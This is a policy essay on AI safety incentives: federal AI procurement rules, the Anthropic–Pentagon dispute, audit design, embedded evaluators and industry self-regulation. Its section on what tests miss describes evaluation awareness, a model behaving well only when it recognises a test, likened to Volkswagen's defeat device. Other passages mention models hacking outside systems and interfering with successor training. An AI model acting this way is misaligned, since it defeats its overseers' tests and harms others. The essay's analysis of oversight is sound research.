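In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight, although officials can waive these requirements. Contracts must support these practices. M-25-22 also directs agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and favour American AI.

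These rules mainly cover safe use by the agency. A model used in a benefits office could meet them and still help a criminal build a weapon elsewhere. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, added conditions on truthfulness and political neutrality, based on President Donald Trump's order against "woke AI".

GSA then wrote a standard contract clause, which it published in March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The June revision narrowed the title to the safeguarding of data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made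 further changes, and the final clause took effect on October 19.

The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, AI agent or similar product that handles government data. The safety terms below come from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Subject | Term | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | the government may run automated checks for safety, bias and truthfulness | the company need not reach a stated score |
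| Weaker safeguards | the company must report a change that materially weakens them within seven days | the agency may use the weakened model for a week |
| Violations | the company must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | this covers the contract, not every incident involving the model |
| Suspension | the agency may stop using the model at any time | other customers can continue |
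| Removal costs | a company at fault pays if the government ends the contract and has to remove the model | at most 25 percent of the affected order |

The clause gives agencies useful information and a quick way to protect themselves, but it does not require them to buy only from developers that take precautions against catastrophe. The example developer could keep its $15 million in federal profit without adopting the measure. The most valuable addition would be an eligibility rule based on a few tests that officials can check.

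GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its own regulations and has not yet followed it with a formal rulemaking, so a later administration could withdraw it fairly easily. There is little evidence that the clause will influence private contracts. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy all three of the clause's protections, which are notice, early access to a replacement model and tests run by the customer. But this is one writer's advice, and a small business has much less power than GSA to insist on these terms.

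The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted a similar provision in the March draft. This rule stops a supplier from using its terms to cancel its obligations, but it could also override a limit the supplier set for safety reasons.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the government used its purchasing power against a supplier's own safety limits. Anthropic had a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department. Its terms had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

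Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Officials said Anthropic had suggested they call the company during an operation to request an exception, which would be a serious weakness in a military system.

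Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. That day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. That estimate is at least 20 times the contract's annual value because the measures also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. The government did not dispute the estimate in court, though a company in a lawsuit has a reason to give a high one.

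Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | mostly for Anthropic | for the department, 2–1 |
| Was it a genuine security risk? | no, the evidence was too weak | the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable |
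| Free speech | the government punished Anthropic for criticising it | the court rejected the claim |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not reach or alter Claude after the Pentagon installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before use. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it had no authority to make its contractors boycott Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority on the appeals court in Washington relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

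Lin's decision was still in effect after the Washington ruling, so the department could exclude Anthropic from its own covered purchases. Other agencies kept buying from the company, as GSA's October agreement with it shows. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was preparing to move its classified work to other models by October.

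On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington, D.C., to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

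The dispute matters for safety policy whichever side was right about the two restrictions. If agencies told the example developer to drop its safety measure or lose their business, adopting the measure would cost the developer another $15 million, widening the gap to $45 million. If the ban also cost it $40 million of profit from contractors, the gap would be $85 million. Congress could reduce this danger by letting an agency reject a product that doesn't meet its needs but forbidding the agency to punish the supplier in unrelated markets. Congress could also require notice and a hearing before any wider exclusion.

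### Purchasing rules in the European Union

European law limits purchasing conditions more tightly. Under a 2014 directive, public buyers can require safety features, award points for them and write them into the contract, but the conditions must relate to what they are buying. A city could require tests of the chatbot it plans to use but not of all the developer's other products, so the company could still offer the public a separate version without those tests. The EU relies on the AI Act to cover the rest of the market.

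Experts working with the European Commission have also published model contract clauses for AI, which they updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and audits, and a lighter version covers other systems. These clauses give a buyer more detailed safety duties to enforce than GSA's clause does, but public bodies choose whether to use them.

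Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not happen the same way in Europe. The ordinary purchasing rules there support this, since they list the grounds for excluding a company, limit how long most exclusions last and generally let the company show that it has corrected the problem. Companies have less protection in defence purchases, where a separate 2009 directive lets a buyer exclude a company it considers too unreliable for national security, even on secret evidence. A European defence ministry might therefore have been able to reject Claude too, but neither directive would have let it order its contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

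## Checking that safety claims are true

An agency that buys only from developers with a safety certificate relies on whoever issues the certificate. If careless developers can get one, they have little reason to change. Tax credits, safe harbors, insurance discounts and fines have the same weakness, because they also depend on being able to tell careful companies from careless ones.

The pull of a reward, meaning how much more attractive it makes complying, is

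value of the reward × (chance that a complying company passes − chance that a non-complying company passes).

The example developer earns $15 million a year in profit from federal work. If a company with the safety measure always passes the check and a company without it passes 60 percent of the time, the contract gives the developer a financial incentive of only 0.4 × $15 million, or $6 million a year, to adopt the measure. The same formula applies to a fine on companies that fail.

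| Complying company passes | Non-complying company passes | Pull of the $15 million contract | Reward or fine needed to cover the $30 million gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | never | $15 million | $30 million |
| 100 percent | 60 percent | $6 million | $75 million |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | $4.5 million | $100 million |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | nothing | no amount is enough |

Letting companies choose their auditor can make this worse. Suppose a developer refuses the measure, hires three auditors who each have a 60 percent chance of wrongly passing it, and shows officials only the best report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the developer is 94 percent, and the contract's financial incentive to adopt the measure falls below $1 million.

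### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make auditors more honest. They worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator, as in the inspection experiment described earlier.

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times and measure air and water pollution. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

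The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

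The other 240 plants kept the old system. The researchers re-checked a sample of these plants and found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report pollution within the limit.

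Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Pollution would probably have fallen much less if the regulator had ignored the reports.

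The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

Suppose, for example, that an AI auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years if its report is favourable. An honest but unfavourable report would lose the auditor $5 million. If re-checks expose one false report in five, the penalty for lying must exceed $25 million to keep the auditor honest, an amount that could bankrupt a small firm. If a regulator assigns and pays the auditor instead, the auditor loses no money by reporting honestly.

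Better audits can also change a developer's decision without a larger fine. Suppose the example developer would owe $60 million for failing an audit, and a company without the safety measure passes 60 percent of the time. The expected fine for skipping the measure is $24 million, which is too little to make the developer adopt it. If reforms cut false passes by 80 percent, as in Gujarat, the developer would pass only 12 percent of the time without the measure. The expected fine would rise to about $53 million, and the developer would adopt the measure.

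The Gujarat reforms may not work as well in AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. AI also has few measurements as reliable as those of a chimney's emissions, which a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Honest testers can still get the wrong answer if a product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Since dirty cars could pass, the test gave Volkswagen no reason to build cleaner ones.

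Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models. The scandal has cost the company more than $30 billion. Even a penalty that large does not deter a company confident it won't get caught.

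### What tests of an AI model can miss

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even though nobody programmed it to. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not mean that the model is safe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, among the reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model.

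Suppose an unsafe model recognises 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass at least 80 percent of the time, so a reward for passing loses at least four-fifths of its value as an incentive to make the model safe. Repeating the test helps little if the model can recognise it by the same clue each time. Testers can make their tests more like ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did, and check the model's written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, but neither method is sure to work.

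Rare failures are hard to find even if the model never detects that it is being tested. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, a model would still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the model would fail, and testers may not have thought of those situations.

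Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research points out that the attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so a final test could not have prevented it. A model used only inside the company could also interfere with the training of its successor.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made its model safer or just trained it to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature.

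Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's own safety claims. Cotra objects that companies do not yet make claims precise enough for this. That is a problem with a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users", but much less of one with claims about what the company itself does.

### Practices that auditors can check

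Auditors can check many of a company's practices without being able to predict how its model will behave.

| Claim by the company | Evidence an auditor can examine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It ran the required tests on the version it released. | test logs and a digital fingerprint of the model file | whether the tests would expose a dangerous model |
| It monitors all internal use of the model. | system records and staged incidents | whether the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour |
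| Only authorised staff can copy the model. | access records and attempted break-ins by hired experts | whether a better attacker could succeed |
| Safety research gets a promised share of computing power. | records of computer use | whether the research is any good |
| Executives see staff warnings before a release. | meeting records and interviews | whether they will act on them |

An auditor could have discovered early that OpenAI's safety team was not getting the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised. An auditor could also confirm that the example developer pays for its $40 million measure and uses it every day, but could not confirm that the measure halves the risk of disaster. The government can still reward or require the measure if independent researchers think it works.

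*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for such audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how its managers make decisions and the models it uses only internally. They would need access to staff, the training process and records of computing use. The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

| Assurance level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
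|---|---|---|
| 1 | mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | progressively more, until at level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | not yet feasible, so research and trials come first |

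Level 1 matches the best current practice, so even a good audit today could miss determined deception. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days of an audit.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between a developer and its auditor, and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also says there is an urgent need to explore other ways of paying auditors. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business from the plan, but the Gujarat results support its concern about how auditors are paid.

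Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS notes that earlier versions of the California and New York laws also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. If Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, it will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could reduce the damage by having other experts repeat a random sample of the checks.

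### Boeing's own inspectors

A company's own staff usually understand its product better than officials do, so governments sometimes let them check its safety claims. The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf, while Boeing still pays them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA's experts did not fully understand the change. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Because of that deception, the manuals for airline pilots did not mention the software.

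In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39 percent of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. American aviation relied on such delegation for decades while flying became much safer, but delegation is dangerous when officials know too little to question what the company tells them. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and barred their managers from interfering with that work.

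### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers are now letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Unlike Boeing's inspectors, these evaluators don't answer to the company's managers, but they still need its permission to be there.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to that of employees. Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools. OpenAI followed in November, announcing more limited agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

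| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | none for its November assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | none, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Access | roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
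| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| End | no law obliges Anthropic to continue | after six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027 |

Both evaluators can tell the public about redactions that affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its assessment. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI to carry out that assessment.

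METR has already been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of that evidence might help competitors, which may be a good reason to keep it from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That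 is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. Anthropic compares the arrangement to having examiners work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. A strict ban on social ties would be hard to apply while so few people know how to evaluate these models. Giving evaluators a legal right to stay would be easier and would do more good.

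In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Evaluators who work without payment avoid one conflict of interest, but nonprofits may struggle to work this way on a large scale. The METR team behind the November assessment was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to provide other evaluators, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A law could require every frontier developer to pay into a common fund and let a regulator choose the evaluators. If five developers each paid $4 million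 a year, the fund would receive $20 million annually.

### The government's testing centre

A regulator can also test models itself. Companies then don't pay the testers, but the testers are exposed to political pressure. The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

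Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre, and that staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

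A company might also fear that officials would use a bad test result to punish it, since the administration has already tried to shut Anthropic out of military work over a contract dispute. Either kind of interference makes results less useful, because a careful company could fail and a careless one could pass. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing.

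Another weakness is CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a quarter of what the example developer would spend on one safety measure. Congress could give the centre a larger budget, a director with a fixed term whom the president could remove only for misconduct, and a duty to publish its findings by a set deadline. It could also have outside experts repeat a random sample of the centre's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

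## Putting the instruments together

Even with accurate audits, federal contracts give the example developer only half of the $30 million it needs to adopt its safety measure. Most other instruments also fall short at their current sizes, so a government usually has to combine several. The United States has done this with nuclear power for more than 40 years, using inspections by other companies, insurance discounts and a regulator that can close a plant.

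### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The owners of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

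The institute shares the ratings with the industry but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting where the head of the institute showed the ratings to chief executives. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among people whose own businesses might not survive another accident.

A bad rating also costs a plant money, because a mutual insurer that the plant owners set up considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Membership of the institute is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a blogger hostile to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that a non-member plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

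Devanney thinks Three Mile Island made nuclear plant owners realise that they insured one another, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them all pay after a severe accident. This fits Friedman's prediction that AI developers would monitor each other if they shared the bill for a disaster. But the accident also made owners fear the public and the regulator, so nobody can say how much the shared bill mattered.

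Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The institute criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down. Early the next year, the institute sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. The plant stayed closed until 1989. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, far less than it lost by going two years without the plant's electricity.

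Devanney considers the institute far more effective than the NRC. At Peach Bottom, though, each seems to have needed the other, because the institute understood the plant's problems early but only the NRC could close it.

American plants did become safer. Significant events, such as a shutdown with complications, fell from an average of 0.44 per plant in 1990 to 0.03 in 2000. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator had also become stricter, and owners were learning that a well-run plant made more money.

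### What AI shares with nuclear power

| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | a few dozen | about five |
| Reputation | one accident hurt every owner | partly shared |
| Competition | most owners had a local monopoly | intense |
| Foreign rivals | none that could take their customers | Chinese developers |
| Good practice | fairly well understood, partly from the navy's reactors | disputed for the worst risks |
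| Regulator | able to close any plant | none with a clear legal power to block a model |
| Bill for a disaster | shared by all owners | not shared |

The small number of AI companies makes peer inspection practical, but the lack of competition among nuclear plants will be much harder to reproduce. A nuclear plant in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to prevent a leak, whereas an AI developer that lets a rival's engineers into its offices may reveal its next product.

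Such a system can survive competition once it exists. About half of America's reactors later passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety got worse (*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, 2014). But those companies had a strong reason to be careful, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut for repairs. An AI developer, by contrast, can gain customers by releasing a model before it finishes testing.

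Foreign rivals create another difficulty. If American developers agreed to delay a dangerous product, some customers could switch to a Chinese one. Customers would be less likely to switch because of a rule that cost developers money but didn't delay their products.

### Voluntary programmes with little behind them

The chemical industry also tried to repair its reputation after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a program whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the program's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or punish members that broke the codes.

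Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of more than 3,000 plants, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other companies.

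But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes in AI may reduce embarrassing failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, but do much less about harms that nobody traces to the developer.

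The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme began in 1991. It was named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. More than 1,000 companies joined, and industry reached the second goal a year early.

That success is less impressive than it looks because it was measured from a baseline three years before the programme started, so it includes some earlier reductions. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon still found in 1999 that the programme had led participants in the chemical industry to cut releases. But in 2006 Gamper-Rabindran left out two chemicals that the law already required companies to phase out, and found that participation had not reduced emissions of the rest in several major industries. An AI programme could similarly overstate its success by counting tests that companies already had to run.

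Government oversight affects whether companies keep such promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied factories that had promised to police themselves. The factories were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record. Regulators therefore seem to do best by watching all companies closely and welcoming promises made freely. They still need ordinary enforcement for companies with poor records.

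### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has more structure than Responsible Care had at first. Each company is to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls and gets faults fixed
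- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord covers models in training, which helps because several recent incidents happened before release. The board committee could also be useful, because a committee that heard internal safety warnings directly would find it harder to claim ignorance later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

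But the auditor's task is narrow. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for assessments of whether the controls "are operating as intended", so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as the company intended.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

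| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working in their offices, so hiring one may change little for them, but the other signatories may have more to do.

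| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | the institute | the trade association | each company, for now |
| Who checks | teams from the institute and other plants | mainly the company itself | an auditor that the company hires |
| Who learns of a bad result | rival executives and the regulator | few outsiders | the company's board |
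| What follows | higher premiums, or closure by the regulator in the worst cases | nothing | nothing stated |

On this comparison, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute. It gives the example developer no further reason to buy the safety measure, because the developer could leave the measure out of its own standards without losing money.

Other parts of the government could give the accord some force. Federal prosecutors cite it in their December guidance, so a company that follows it may more easily get credit for its compliance programme. But the Justice Department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley reported. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the White House task force responsible for the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His agency can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a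 public promise, although it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It is also hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, so the companies' January standards matter more than the accord itself.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February. Stan notes that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

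The task force could make the accord much stronger without waiting for Congress. It could ask the companies to accept one common standard and to send their auditors' findings to the government, and a company that refused would at least have to explain why.

### Adding up the example

The safety measure costs the example developer $40 million a year. Suppose three instruments give it reasons to buy the measure:

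- Liability saves it $10 million a year.
- A $100 million fine for refusing, with a 20 percent chance of detection, adds $20 million.
- Federal contracts that require the measure add $15 million in profit.

The total is $45 million, so the developer buys the measure and comes out $5 million ahead. Even two of the three combined would not have been enough.

| Change to the mix | Liability | Fine | Contracts | Total | Does the developer buy the measure? |
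|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $20 million | $15 million | $45 million | yes |
| Unconditional immunity from lawsuits | nothing | $20 million | $15 million | $35 million | no |
| Weak audits of the contract condition | $10 million | $20 million | $6 million | $36 million | no |
| Immunity only with the measure | $20 million | $20 million | $15 million | $55 million | yes |
| Detection rises to 30 percent | $10 million | $30 million | $15 million | $55 million | yes |
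| Fine capped at $1 million | $10 million | $0.2 million | $15 million | $25.2 million | no |

If immunity is unconditional, the developer drops the measure even though the fine and the contracts remain. A legislature that grants immunity to please the industry can therefore undo the work of the agencies that impose the fine and award the contracts. Weak audits of the contract condition also lead the developer to drop the measure, because they leave the combined incentives $4 million too small.

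Making immunity conditional on the measure raises the total to $55 million, but the people hurt in a disaster would get nothing, and the developer was going to buy the measure anyway. Better detection produces the same $55 million without taking anything from victims. It also strengthens both the contract condition and the fines if the auditors who check the condition pass their findings to the officials who impose the fines.

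The original mix has little room for error. It fails if the chance of detection drops below 15 percent, or if the measure delays a product and costs the developer more than $5 million in profit. Governments don't know a company's costs this precisely, so they should set the incentives well above the minimum. A larger fine is the cheapest way to do this. A $160 million fine would have an expected cost to the developer of $32 million and would make the contracts unnecessary for this purpose.

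Running the system also costs money. The measure gains society only $10 million a year. If officials and auditors together spend more than that on each developer, the policy costs society more than it gains, unless their work also prevents other harms. This is a reason to use the same inspections and records for several instruments.

### Instruments that weaken each other

The drawback of sharing evidence is that one bad certificate can weaken several instruments at once. Suppose a government offers contracts, a tax credit and an insurance discount, each worth $15 million, to any developer with the same certificate. If only careful developers can get the certificate, the three instruments give developers a $45 million incentive to be careful. If 60 percent of careless developers can get it too, the incentive falls to $18 million, because a careless developer can expect $27 million on average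 anyway. The government should therefore keep at least one instrument, such as liability, that does not depend on the certificate.

An agency must also consider the other instruments when it decides how lenient to be toward self-reported violations. With liability and contracts in place, the developer still saves $15 million by refusing the measure. The fine for a self-reported violation must therefore be more than $15 million, or the developer will refuse the measure and report itself every year. The fine must also be less than the $20 million the developer expects to pay if it hides the violation. An agency that didn't know about the contracts could easily set the fine outside this range.

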